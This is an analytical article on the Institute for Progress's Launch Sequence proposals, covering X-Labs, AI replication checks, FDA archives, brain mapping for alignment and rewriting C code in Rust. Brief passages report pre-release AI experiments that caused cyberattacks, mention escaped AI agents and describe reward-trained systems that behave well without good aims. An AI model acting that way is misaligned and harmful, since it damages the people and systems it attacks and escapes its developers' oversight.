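# The Launch Sequence: the Institute for Progress proposals for AI-enabled science and security

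## Origins of the collection and its case for defensive acceleration

The Launch Sequence is a collection of sixteen project proposals that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published in August and September 2025. Each describes something the United States could build to prepare for advanced artificial intelligence, such as a shared database, a new kind of laboratory or a programme to repair insecure software. Each also explains why companies would not build it soon enough on their own. Nine of the proposals are meant to speed up science with AI, and the other seven are meant to protect people against dangers that AI creates or makes worse. In January 2026 IFP invited new proposals and turned the collection into a rolling programme.

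The security half of the collection draws on defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangers they guard against. The approach appeals to people who take the risks of AI seriously but distrust the usual remedies of restricting the technology or slowing it down. Much of the case for the collection depends on how far protective technologies can reduce these risks without those remedies.

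### IFP and the making of the collection

Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp launched the Institute for Progress (IFP) in January 2022. In *Progress is a policy choice*, Stapp and Watney (2022) described its mission as accelerating scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". They chose their subjects by asking whether a problem was important, tractable and neglected. This test comes from effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. IFP's *Team* page lists five areas of work: metascience (the study of how institutions fund and organise research), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology.

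Foundations fund most of the work of the Institute for Progress (IFP). Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* page records a grant of $2,215,000 in October 2021, before the public launch, and Open Philanthropy later recommended three more grants worth $9,341,660 over three years. IFP also names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation as funders, and says it refuses money from corporations and foreign governments. The EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* page lists the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, among IFP's early backers. Open Philanthropy has a separate programme on risks from advanced AI, so IFP shares a major funder with the AI safety researchers whose proposals it criticises.

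The Institute for Progress (IFP) invited contributors to write for *The Launch Sequence*. It later described the question they had to answer as what America needs to build before advanced AI arrives, but will not build fast enough by default. Emma Kumleben, Santi Ruiz and Beez Africa edited the essays, and three members of IFP's technology team, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Tim Hwang, wrote a foreword. According to the dates in *The Launch Sequence*, fifteen essays appeared with the foreword on 11 August 2025. The sixteenth, by Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm, followed on 23 September.

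A forum post announcing the release, *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, credits the essays to "guest authors". That is mostly right, though Watney wrote one of them and IFP lists another author, Miles Brundage, as a non-resident senior fellow. Several other authors work on what they propose. For instance, Sella Nevo works on the security of AI models at the research organisation RAND, and Simon Grimm works on detecting pathogens at the Nucleic Acid Observatory. These authors know their fields, and some would gain if a funder took their advice.

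Fist, Burga and Hwang, in *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword, give three tests for including a project:

- Existing commercial incentives make it unlikely to happen by default.
- Someone can achieve it, or fully set it up, by 2030.
- Rapid progress in AI makes it particularly important.

The first is the hardest to check, because it rests on a forecast of what companies will leave undone.

### The link to the American Science Acceleration Project

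The 2030 date matches that of a Senate initiative. RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025) reports that Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, announced the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) on 14 March 2025, which is meant to make American science ten times faster by 2030. The *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)* page from Senator Heinrich's office lists five pillars: data, computing, AI, collaboration and the process that takes a discovery to market.

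The senators then asked the public for ideas. Senator Heinrich's office promised in *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements* that the answers would guide legislation in the same Congress. Senators Heinrich and Rounds' *ASAP Request for Information* set a deadline of 30 June 2025 and asked, among other things, what infrastructure would make scientists more productive, who should pay to build and run it, and which new kinds of institution were worth trying. The IFP essays addressed much the same questions six weeks later. In a statement on the collection's page, Heinrich thanks IFP for coordinating "AI Moonshot proposals to help guide ASAP's efforts", and his office lists IFP among the initiative's endorsers. So IFP gathered ideas with ASAP in mind. It is harder to tell whether any of the sixteen essays were also submitted as formal responses, because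 the two offices keep the responses private.

Alondra Nelson (2025) was an early critic of ASAP's speed target. In *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, an editorial in *Science*, she found hope in a bipartisan initiative at a time of deep cuts to research, but warned that acceleration alone would worsen old weaknesses in the American innovation system. The collection partly escapes this objection because it aims to speed up particular neglected things. Not all AI safety advocates shared Nelson's worry. *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presents faster discovery and national security as compatible aims.

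### The argument of the foreword

Fist and colleagues start from path dependence, the idea that early choices constrain later ones. The Institute for Progress had argued in its founding essay that where and when a technology emerges matters as much as which technology it is. Fist and colleagues think this is especially true of AI, for three reasons. First, the most powerful models are general-purpose, so they have a wide range of good and bad uses. Second, many harmful abilities can also be used for protection. A system that can find a flaw in a computer program helps a criminal to exploit it and a maintainer to repair it, so a great deal depends on who has the system first. Third, progress is sensitive to starting conditions, because AI improves fastest where training data are plentiful or where physical constraints don't slow it down. Supplying the missing data for a protective use might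 therefore make the defence arrive before the attack instead of after it.

Markets will not reliably produce the better order. Companies have little reason to fund public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay. Fist and colleagues give the examples of automated replication of studies, research on treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience. Companies may also spend too little on protection. An AI company has some reason to prevent misuse of its models, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Fist and colleagues estimate that technical research on misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) makes up about 2% of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. The funding figure dates from 2025 and was soon out of date. By January 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to AI resilience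 and curing diseases.

Can a government steer technology at all? Fist and colleagues offer three American precedents:

- Nuclear nonproliferation. President Roosevelt classified fission research in 1942, and later governments worked to keep the bomb from spreading. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. The authors count two that developed weapons in that time and four more since.
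- The Human Genome Project. To counter private patents on genetic sequences, the government paid for sequencing tools and put the results in the public domain.
- Operation Warp Speed. During the COVID-19 pandemic the first Trump administration used market incentives, coordination across agencies and faster regulation to get an mRNA vaccine in nine months, which the authors reckon at more than ten times the normal speed.

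These cases don't fully support the argument. All three are successes, so they cannot show how often such efforts fail. Warp Speed began when the pandemic was already under way, so it is evidence that a government can speed up a defence against a visible danger, but much of the collection proposes defences against dangers that were still forecasts in 2025. The nuclear case involved secrecy and central control, methods the authors distrust elsewhere. They concede that AI differs from all three technologies and expect to need a mix of strategies.

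Four principles guide that mix. One is to exploit what the authors call the "jagged frontier", the uneven pace at which AI improves across fields. AI improves quickly where a model can take in a field's knowledge as data and people can check answers fast and use the results at once. Programming meets all three conditions, but particle physics does not, because accelerators produce data slowly and at great expense. Watching the frontier should give a warning period, or "adaptation buffer", between the first signs of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. It should also show when to wait. For example, proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been prohibitively expensive in 2025, so the authors would rather fix slow government procurement first and buy the proofs once AI makes them cheap.

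They also want policymakers to consider the harm done when progress stalls. Before modern science and industry, half of all children died before adulthood. They cite a list by Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker, of medical technologies that, once they existed, would together save about 3.6 million lives a year, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults. The foreword does not estimate how much sooner AI would deliver them.

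A third principle is to redesign the institutions of science. Researchers wait up to 20 months for a grant, and lead scientists spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. Small grants to individual professors are also poorly suited to AI research that needs large computers and staff engineers. The Launch Sequence calls for the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation to make more use of Other Transaction Authority (OTA), a legal power that lets some US agencies fund work outside the usual grant and contract rules. An agency could use it to fund a whole institution or to pay out small sums quickly.

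Another organisational form that recurs in the proposals is the Focused Research Organization (FRO), a time-limited non-profit with a full-time team that works to remove one defined technical bottleneck. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Focused Research Organization to Quantify Ocean Carbon* describes a suitable project, in which the team wants to build open-source computing infrastructure. The infrastructure would benefit the public, but building it requires close coordination at the pace of a start-up. A university laboratory is poorly organised for such work, and a company could not easily charge for the result.

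The last principle is to adapt to uncertainty. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann foresaw the risk of climate change and that semiconductors would enable automation, but in the same essay he wrongly predicted widespread cheap nuclear energy. Fist and colleagues conclude that governments should measure AI better and build broad coalitions. Their model for such a coalition is the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, which drew support from both national security officials and advocates of basic science. This reasoning helps explain why the collection includes both science and security projects.

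### Buterin, and differential technology development

Fist and colleagues say they subscribe to the basic logic of "My techno-optimism", a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that if destructive technologies became widely available, the only protection might be ubiquitous surveillance or a single world power. Buterin's essay answered this kind of pessimism. According to the foreword, he accepts that new technologies could lead to disaster but thinks the response could too, if it destroys democratic values or concentrates power. He instead proposes a broad research programme on defensive technologies that avoids central control.

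They also draw on differential technology development, the older idea of influencing the order of invention so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. They cite a 2022 paper on it by Sandbrink and colleagues, but call the original conception incomplete because it deals only with the risks of new technology. They argue that even if AI created no new dangers, people would still die of tuberculosis, and that today's problems may turn out to be the most important ones of the future. They therefore think a complete strategy also speeds up beneficial inventions that don't protect people from AI.

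That is a reasonable extension, but differential technology development also requires planners to ask whether each project brings a danger closer. None of the three tests for inclusion in The Launch Sequence includes this question, although the collection warns that AI able to speed up medical research could also help someone engineer a biological weapon.

### Where defence may not be enough

Fist and colleagues limit their claim by field. In cybersecurity, they write, accelerating defence "may be sufficient", because defenders can deploy the same AI abilities as quickly as attackers can. For example, Google's AI agent Big Sleep had recently found a flaw known only to attackers in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program, and defenders patched it before attackers could use it.

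Defence looks harder in parts of biology. A terrorist group might use AI design tools to make a deadly and highly transmissible virus. Flexible vaccine platforms and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect the air with ultraviolet light, would help, but the worst pandemics would spread faster than either could be deployed. The authors therefore also want controls, mainly a requirement that DNA manufacturers screen the sequences customers order and verify customers' identities. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has kept to this position. The June *IFP Update* (2026) describes an open letter, co-organised by IFP, urging Congress to require such screening. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

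This makes the foreword's treatment of AI licensing harder to follow. Under a compute-threshold licence, a developer would need official permission for any model whose training used more than a set amount of calculation. Fist and colleagues mention the idea as an example of "brittle, top-down control", a criticism that they attribute to others and accept without spelling it out. There is a good argument for the word "brittle". The amount of calculation is only a rough stand-in for danger, and as training methods improve, a developer can reach the same ability with less of it. A fixed threshold then misses more and more capable models, and a national licence does not bind developers abroad. The authors expect dangerous abilities to spread quickly, and complain that too few safety researchers plan for AI that is "widely available and too cheap to meter". (The subject of that sentence is "superintelligence"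 in the PDF of the foreword and "powerful AI" on the Institute for Progress web page.)

The complaint that licensing is "top-down" is weaker coming from IFP, which also supports top-down measures such as compulsory DNA screening and export controls on advanced AI technology. The authors call export controls a crucial tool against China, while admitting that they cannot preserve the American lead forever. If an imperfect control is worth having because it buys time, a licence for the largest training runs might be worth having for the same reason. The criticism counts against licensing as a complete solution, but leaves open whether it would be a useful supplement to defence.

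MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the most alarming AI incidents of summer 2026 happened before the models were released. Badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Fist and colleagues hoped to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time between a model's first internal use and its wide availability, but in these cases the models did their damage during that time. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research.

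A defender of the IFP approach can answer that well-secured software keeps out both human intruders and escaped AI agents, and that rules for a few American laboratories do nothing about the next developer to reach the same ability. Others reject restraint on broader grounds, as Daniel Castro did in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). These replies are strongest for cybersecurity, where a fix can be released in days, and weakest for biology, where IFP already concedes the need for controls.

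*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). The company leaders' request weakens the view that faster defence can replace restraint, because they see new abilities first and would lose money by waiting. It does not weaken the case for the projects themselves, because a slower pace would give their builders more time to finish.

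## The proposals for faster science

Some of the nine science essays propose a dataset or facility, and others propose changes to how the government funds research or how scientists check it. The Institute for Progress included structural reforms because it expects AI to run into old obstacles, such as slow drug approvals and scientific datasets that developers cannot use. The budgets range from about $2.5 million for a library of drug-approval documents to more than $8 billion over seven years for the largest version of a network of new research institutes.

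### Funding institutions instead of projects

Most federal science money goes to individual investigators for short, separate projects. Watney, in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, takes the R01 as the main example. This is the standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and it usually pays one lead investigator to carry out a project specified in advance. The Institute for Progress web page gives the budget as around $600,000 a year for three to five years, or $1.8 million to $3 million altogether. (The PDF of the essay gives $600,000 as the total for the whole period.)

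Like the foreword, Watney argues that such grants are poorly suited to AI research. He adds that few university laboratories employ all the machine learning researchers, software engineers and subject specialists this research needs. Graduate students and postdocs do much of the work in those laboratories and take their experience with them when they leave.

As evidence, Watney points to three AI systems that came from elsewhere. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and Google built GNoME, which predicts new crystals. The philanthropically funded Arc Institute developed Evo 2, a model of genomes. These cases support the claim that large, stable teams do this work well. They are weaker evidence that the government must pay for such teams, since two of the three systems came from a company. Ordinary public funding also contributed to AlphaFold, which learned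 from protein structures that government-funded scientists had spent years collecting.

Watney proposes 25 "X-Labs", independent research institutions that would each receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. There would be four types of award:

- **X01 (Excellence)** would fund institutes for open-ended basic research. Agencies would choose the best people and leave the choice of projects to them.
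- **X02 (Execution)** would fund teams that remove one defined bottleneck, such as a missing dataset. This is the award for Focused Research Organizations (FROs).
- **X03 (Experimentation)** would fund organisations that pass the money on to early ideas. Agencies would judge them on their whole portfolio, as investors judge a fund.
- **X04 (Exploration)** would give new teams $1 million to $3 million over two years to plan an institution and test the concept before applying for one of the larger awards.

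The 25 labs would cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year. Watney puts this at about 1% of the combined science budgets of NIH, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy. NIH and NSF could start without a new law, because both already have Other Transaction Authority (OTA). They would need staff who know how to write agreements under this authority, and Watney suggests hiring them from the defence research agency DARPA and NASA. NSF has since named one of its own programmes X-Labs.

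No more than 70% of the labs could renew their funding for a second term. With 25 labs, at least eight would lose their place after seven years, however good they were. This would make room for newcomers and prevent the programme from becoming a permanent income for its first winners. But the cap suits the X01 labs poorly. Watney's list of historical models includes Bell Labs, which ran from 1925 to 1996, and the British Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which opened in 1962 and is still running. These labs were strong partly because they lasted. A looser cap for X01 labs would keep most of the benefit.

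The same list contains only successes and organisations too young to judge, so it doesn't show how often such institutions fail. It also includes DARPA as a model for the X03 awards, although the essay elsewhere criticises DARPA for funding by project. Watney would have a small group of expert reviewers choose the labs, partly by taste. That might help unusual ideas but also favour people the reviewers already know. The essay's main safeguard is to use some X03 money to study which selection methods work.

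### Checking papers and testing AI

Much published research does not hold up when other scientists check it. In *The Replication Engine*, Abel Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli cite a large psychology project in which only a third to a half of the studies replicated. Checking by hand is slow. The Many Labs project replicated fewer than 30 psychology studies over several years, while scientists publish about three million papers a year.

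Brodeur and Barbarioli want AI agents to check the calculations in every quantitative paper when the author submits it. The process would work like this:

1. The author uploads the paper and its code to a journal, whose submission system passes them to a shared cloud service.
2. One agent reads the paper and extracts the methods and results.
3. The service rebuilds the software environment that the authors used. A second agent runs the code there and compares the output with the paper.
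4. A third agent looks for coding errors and irregularities in the data.
5. A fourth agent repeats the analysis with other reasonable choices, to see whether the main results survive.
6. The agents give each part of the analysis a badge: green for full agreement, amber for small differences that the author should look at, and red for a serious error or a gap in the evidence.
7. The editors and authors decide what to do. If the journal publishes the paper, readers can see the results of the checks.

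The service would also keep two public maps, one of how unverified claims spread through citations and one of groups of collaborators whose work is unusually fragile.

NSF would pay $3 million a year for a three-year pilot, and the office of the US Chief Technology Officer would add $1 million in computing credits. The pilot would cover 2,500 papers in its first year and 15,000 by the end, at roughly $670 each. Publishers and universities would then take over the costs.

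Despite its title, the essay mostly describes reproduction, which means getting the same result from the same data, rather than replication, which means repeating the study with new data. One of its examples is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. The theory failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments, but checking the original calculations might have found nothing wrong. The engine is better suited to another example, the spreadsheet errors that misled a debate about government debt in the early 2010s. A finding with a green badge could still be false, because the badge would show only that the authors had calculated correctly.

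Paul Gertler, Sebastian Galiani and Mauricio Romero tried to reproduce 203 studies, according to BITSS, a research transparency initiative. Where authors had supplied the code for their estimates, it ran only 40% of the time. The team could reproduce the final tables and figures from the raw data in only 14% of the studies. An AI agent can repair code that fails because of an outdated software package, but it cannot supply data that the authors never shared.

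Some early automated results are encouraging. Science Replication, a small project that assesses social science papers, reports that it reproduced all six tables of a 2023 paper on irrigation and hunger in Niger, after translating the analysis from one programming language to another. For each of four other papers, it reports reproducing only one or two coefficients. *Social Science Replicability Infrastructure*, which began in 2025, is working on the same problem. A handful of successes is too few for a journal to estimate how often the agents would wrongly pass or fail a paper.

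That error rate matters because Brodeur and Barbarioli want federal agencies to require badges for grants from the third year, before the pilot has finished, and they set no limit on mistakes. A scientist could then lose a grant because of a wrong red badge. It would be safer to keep the badges advisory until humans have rechecked a random sample of them. Full replications with new data will remain expensive, so a later Institute for Progress essay on biomedicine is about when a replication is a better investment than a new study.

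In *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), Séb Krier and Zhengdong Wang want to use tests to steer AI. They observe that AI developers work hard to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, most of which industry and universities design to suit products or publications. They propose an office called Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science (TELOS), probably inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would pay outside experts to build tests of public importance and publish the rankings. A 12-month pilot would cost $50 million, half for five evaluations and half for running the office. In *Progress over Points* (2025), Jin, Hendryx and Nath similarly argue for benchmarks in which a better score is itself a scientific advance.

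Krier and Wang develop the example of drug trials. TELOS would pay for a large anonymised dataset of past trials and challenge AI systems to predict success in Phase III, the large late-stage trials, from early data. A model may already have read how a past trial ended, so a fair test would need trials that are still running, and their results can take years. Ordinary tests, by contrast, quickly become too easy. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which the essay cites as an influential benchmark, was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026.

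### Missing data

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a file on it. Ruxandra Teslo's *Biotech's Lost Archive* explains that the file begins as an application to test the drug on people, with manufacturing plans, animal study results and a protocol for the first human trials. The company adds clinical results as they arrive, along with most of its correspondence with the FDA. By the time the company asks for approval, the file can run to 20,000 pages.

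Start-up founders told Teslo they would most like to see the part on chemistry, manufacturing and controls, which describes how a company makes the drug and keeps its quality constant. This work accounts for 13–17% of research and development spending. Large companies can check their own old files, but a start-up has to hire consultants or guess. A study of 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 attributed 30–55% of large firms' advantage in approval times to their familiarity with the process. AI could widen the gap. Novo Nordisk says that a model trained on its own archive cut the time to write a clinical study report from 12 weeks to 10 minutes.

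The files stay secret because the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The FDA must warn a company before releasing its documents, and the company can object. Teslo writes in the main text that the agency can override an objection only by proving that disclosure would not cause substantial competitive harm, but the appendix is more up to date. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm test and held that information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private. A 2016 law still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a document, but a federal appeals court decided in 2022 that harm to the company's commercial interests is enough.

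The age of a drug's file makes little difference to what the FDA releases. Researchers who hoped to use an HIV drug against leukaemia once asked the agency for its file, more than 20 years after Hoffmann-La Roche had abandoned the drug. The FDA released 464 pages, none about manufacturing.

Teslo proposes getting around the law by buying the files from bankrupt companies, so that the FDA would not have to disclose anything. A bankruptcy judge can approve the sale of a company's assets, including its regulatory documents. A fund with public or philanthropic money would watch for such sales, bid for non-exclusive rights, remove personal details and put the files in a searchable public library. In one earlier bankruptcy, two complete files sold for $25,000 each. Teslo wants 20 files for each of five types of drug, which would cost $2.5 million at that price.

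The proposal is ingenious and cheap enough to try. The price is uncertain because it comes from a single case and leaves out the cost of lawyers and engineers. It may also be too low, because publishing a trade secret ends its protection, so even a non-exclusive sale would make the asset less valuable to anyone hoping to revive the drug. Teslo answers that a serious buyer could outbid the fund, but then the most promising files would be the most likely to stay private.

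The sample would also be skewed. Bankrupt companies leave many early applications and few approved drugs, so the training data for an AI model would contain few examples of success. A hundred files are probably more useful as a library that an existing model can search than as training data for a new one.

The FDA opened another source in July 2025, a month before the essay appeared, when it began publishing its rejection letters. BioSpace's *FDA Publishes Cache of Complete Response Letters in Bid for ‘Radical Transparency’* counts more than 200 in the first release. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that companies have since become more open about why the agency turned them down. The letters would help an AI model learn the FDA's objections, but they can't replace the manufacturing section of a full file.

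In *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that machine learning could find good antimicrobial peptides if it had more data. These short chains of amino acids kill bacteria, and resistance to them seems to develop slowly. One of the best databases holds just under 4,000 peptides, many of them from frogs and other amphibians. Tabarrok proposes that the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of NIH, first merge the existing collections for less than $5 million. It would then pay laboratories to make and test a million peptides within five years, and publish all the results, including the failures. Tabarrok's upper limit of $350 million assumes retail prices of up to $200 per peptide. Printing peptides onto cellulose sheets can cost less than 1% of that price, so testing would probably be the main expense.

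AI already finds active peptides without this database. Santos-Júnior, Torres and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to predict nearly a million antimicrobial peptides in the world's microbes, and 79 of the 100 they tested worked in the laboratory. Penn Today describes a model that searched more than 40 million venom peptides in hours and identified 386 candidates. Tabarrok's plan therefore looks most valuable for its tests of human toxicity, since a drug must kill bacteria without harming the patient.

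Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm think AI developers have plenty of data left to use. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), they put the largest known training set at about 180 terabytes and the world's digital data at 180 zettabytes, a billion times more. Hospitals, banks and companies keep most of it private because they lose control of anything they share. Trask and Strahm propose "attribution-based control", in which data owners could decide which AI predictions their data supports, and perhaps charge for each one, while users could choose which sources to rely on. This requires a model with separable parts for different sources, and encryption or secure hardware to keep the data hidden. DARPA would build a prototype, NSF would subsidise early users and NIST would write standards. The essay gives no budget.

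The comparison of sizes proves little because most of those zettabytes may be useless to a model. The foreword to the collection acknowledges this and gives more importance to scientific datasets stored on hard drives in agencies and universities. Trask and Strahm also say the extra computing cost would be modest. That is plausible for secure hardware but much less so for calculations on fully encrypted data, which are far slower than ordinary ones. A trial with a few hospitals would be a good way to test this.

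Some of what scientists know has never been recorded. In *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* (2025), Ben Reinhardt gives the example of carbon nanotubes. A published recipe gives the temperature and the catalyst, but may not mention that the reactor needs three hours to settle or that residue from the last run affects the yield. He proposes laboratories that do serious research, record everything from body-camera video to keystrokes, and train AI on the recordings. Sam Rodriques, co-founder of the AI research organisation FutureHouse, says in Asimov Press' *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* that developers have almost no data on how people do science, which supports Reinhardt's premise.

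Congress would authorise $2 billion over eight years, and a joint office of four departments and agencies would run the programme. Twenty pilot labs would get $10 million each, and five of them would continue for another six years. (The total matches the $60 million a year per continuing lab in the essay's recommendations, not the $50 million in its summary.) Reinhardt discusses the dangers more openly than most of the science authors do. A separate security organisation would vet users, and the labs might exclude the riskiest virology and chemistry and remove faces and voices from the recordings. But Reinhardt admits there is "no airtight way" to spread scientific ability without also helping people who want to do harm.

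The case for public money is weaker. Reinhardt expects companies to do this work only in profitable niches, but according to a later Institute for Progress essay, investors have put considerable money into start-ups such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, which apply AI to the whole scientific process. These start-ups may well keep their data to themselves. Reinhardt's labs might also withhold some of theirs, because companies that paid 25–50% of the costs would get preferential access.

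### Laboratories and brain maps

AI can now propose new materials much faster than people can make them. In 17 days, GNoME predicted about 380,000 crystals that appear stable. In *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs*, Yang expects experimental testing to become the main bottleneck and calls for more laboratories in which robots run the experiments and AI uses each result to choose the next one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Automating Scientific Discovery* similarly argues for a competition funded by ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency. Small versions of these laboratories already work, but Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that each tends to handle a narrow range of tasks and that their equipment and software do not connect easily. Common standards for equipment and software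 may therefore be as important as additional robots.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne ask for $150 million over five years for an NSF-supported FRO to map every cell and connection in five small mammal brains: those of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Technicians would expand the tissue, label the cells with molecular barcodes and photograph them with fast light microscopes, and software would trace the connections. Marblestone and Payne expect the cost of a brain map to fall from a projected $1 billion to about $30 million. They disclose a stake in the method. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation that developed the FRO model, and Payne runs E11 Bio, one of its FROs, which is developing the technology.

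Developers train AI systems with reward signals, and a system may learn to behave well without acquiring good aims. Mammals also learn from rewards, but circuits deep in their brains steer them towards bonding, parenting and play. If scientists could see how those circuits are wired, AI developers might be able to build something similar to make their systems safer.

Each step is doubtful. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not what signals they send or how the connections change with learning. Scientists published a nearly complete map of a roundworm's nervous system in 1986, and the map alone did not explain the worm's behaviour. The plan would also compare only a single brain from most of the species, so nobody could tell whether an unusual circuit was typical of the species or unique to that animal. Mammals also fight and deceive as well as cooperate, so researchers would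 have to work out which circuits were worth copying, then translate them into a very different kind of system.

Under the plan, safety researchers would not be invited to search the maps for useful circuits until the fourth year. The maps would be valuable sooner to neuroscientists and to psychiatrists studying conditions such as autism and schizophrenia, in which the brain's wiring may differ subtly. Those uses are a much better reason than AI safety to spend the $150 million.

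## The proposals for cybersecurity, biosecurity and safer AI

The costs in the seven security essays range from about $30 million, for a prototype of AI chips that can prove how they have been used, to tens of billions of dollars, for highly secure data centres. The two essays on ordinary software, which describe using AI to translate old code and to find flaws in it, are the easiest to judge because companies had tried both at scale by the end of 2026.

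### Rewriting old software

Programmers wrote much of the world's basic software in C and C++. These languages let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and an attacker can use such a mistake to steal data or take control. One such mistake, the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, exposed secret keys and other data on at least half a million servers. It was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that had five core developers, and the clean-up cost an estimated $500 million or more.

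Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, in *The Great Refactor* (2025), attribute about 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code to memory errors. They propose eliminating these errors by translating important open-source libraries into Rust, whose compiler rejects code that breaks its rules on memory. A Focused Research Organization would use AI to translate 100 million lines before 2030, for about $100 million. It would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers, especially those that read files or handle network traffic. It would then help the maintainers switch and persuade the people who assemble Linux systems to adopt the new versions.

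Bradley and Sastry estimate that this would save about $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, that attackers exploit about 0.5% of flaws, and that 70% of flaws come from memory errors. They don't give the number of flaws, but it can be calculated from these figures. The expected loss from one flaw is 0.5% of $4.8 million, or $24,000. Translation also avoids the $3,000 repair, so it saves $27,000 for each memory flaw it removes. Saving $2 billion therefore requires removing about 74,000 memory flaws, out of about 106,000 flaws in total. That is close to one flaw per thousand lines of code, which is probably the rate Bradley and Sastry used.

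At exactly one flaw per thousand lines, the 100 million lines contain 70,000 memory flaws. The saving then depends heavily on how many of them attackers exploit:

| Share exploited | Flaws exploited | Incident costs avoided | Repair costs avoided | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7 | $34 million | $210 million | $244 million |
| 0.1% | 70 | $336 million | $210 million | $546 million |
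| 0.5% | 350 | $1.68 billion | $210 million | $1.89 billion |
| 1% | 700 | $3.36 billion | $210 million | $3.57 billion |

The repair savings are doubtful, because without the project nobody would find and fix all 70,000 flaws. Even without them, the project would pay for itself if it prevented about 20 average incidents, equivalent to the exploitation of only 0.03% of the flaws. The estimate may be too low in one respect, because $4.8 million is roughly the cost of a data breach at a single organisation, and a flaw in a popular library can expose thousands of them. But the calculation also assumes that everyone switches to the translated libraries and that translation adds no new flaws.

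The second assumption is the main reason to be wary of translating whole libraries. Old code contains years of small repairs, and a rewrite can lose them. Bradley and Sastry point out that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's security flaws in six years, but Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Microsoft has advertised the more drastic goal of replacing its C and C++ code by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers could modernise several million lines in months.

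Bradley and Sastry propose a validation system in which software would automatically check that each translation behaves like the original, and Rust and security experts would review the result. Their $98.15 million budget covers 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. To read all 100 million lines in five years, each of these engineers would have to read more than 5,000 lines every working day. The automatic checks would therefore have to do nearly all the validation, and they depend on good tests. Bradley and Sastry look for libraries that have few resources but enough tests to validate a translation, and there may not be many.

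In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) show what happens without tests. At Intel, they built a tool for DARPA's TRACTOR programme that translated about 112,000 lines of C from a version-control program into Rust for roughly $2,500. The result compiled with no unsafe code, but much of it didn't work. The help command ran, while the command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of what was stored there. Repairing that command and getting the official benchmark running took eight hours of human work and another $6.50 of AI use.

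The tool did much better when it could use tests during translation. DARPA's evaluators had picked 80 small C projects that use memory in awkward ways, and the best model's translations passed every test in 75 of them. Arvinte and Cornelius also had an AI agent write new tests for 68 C libraries. On average, these tests covered 88% of the branches, cost $13 per library, and guided translation as well as tests written by experts. That would help with neglected libraries. But a test that compares the new code with the old can't reveal a mistake that both share, and Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeTrans* that some kinds of vulnerability in C survive translation into Rust.

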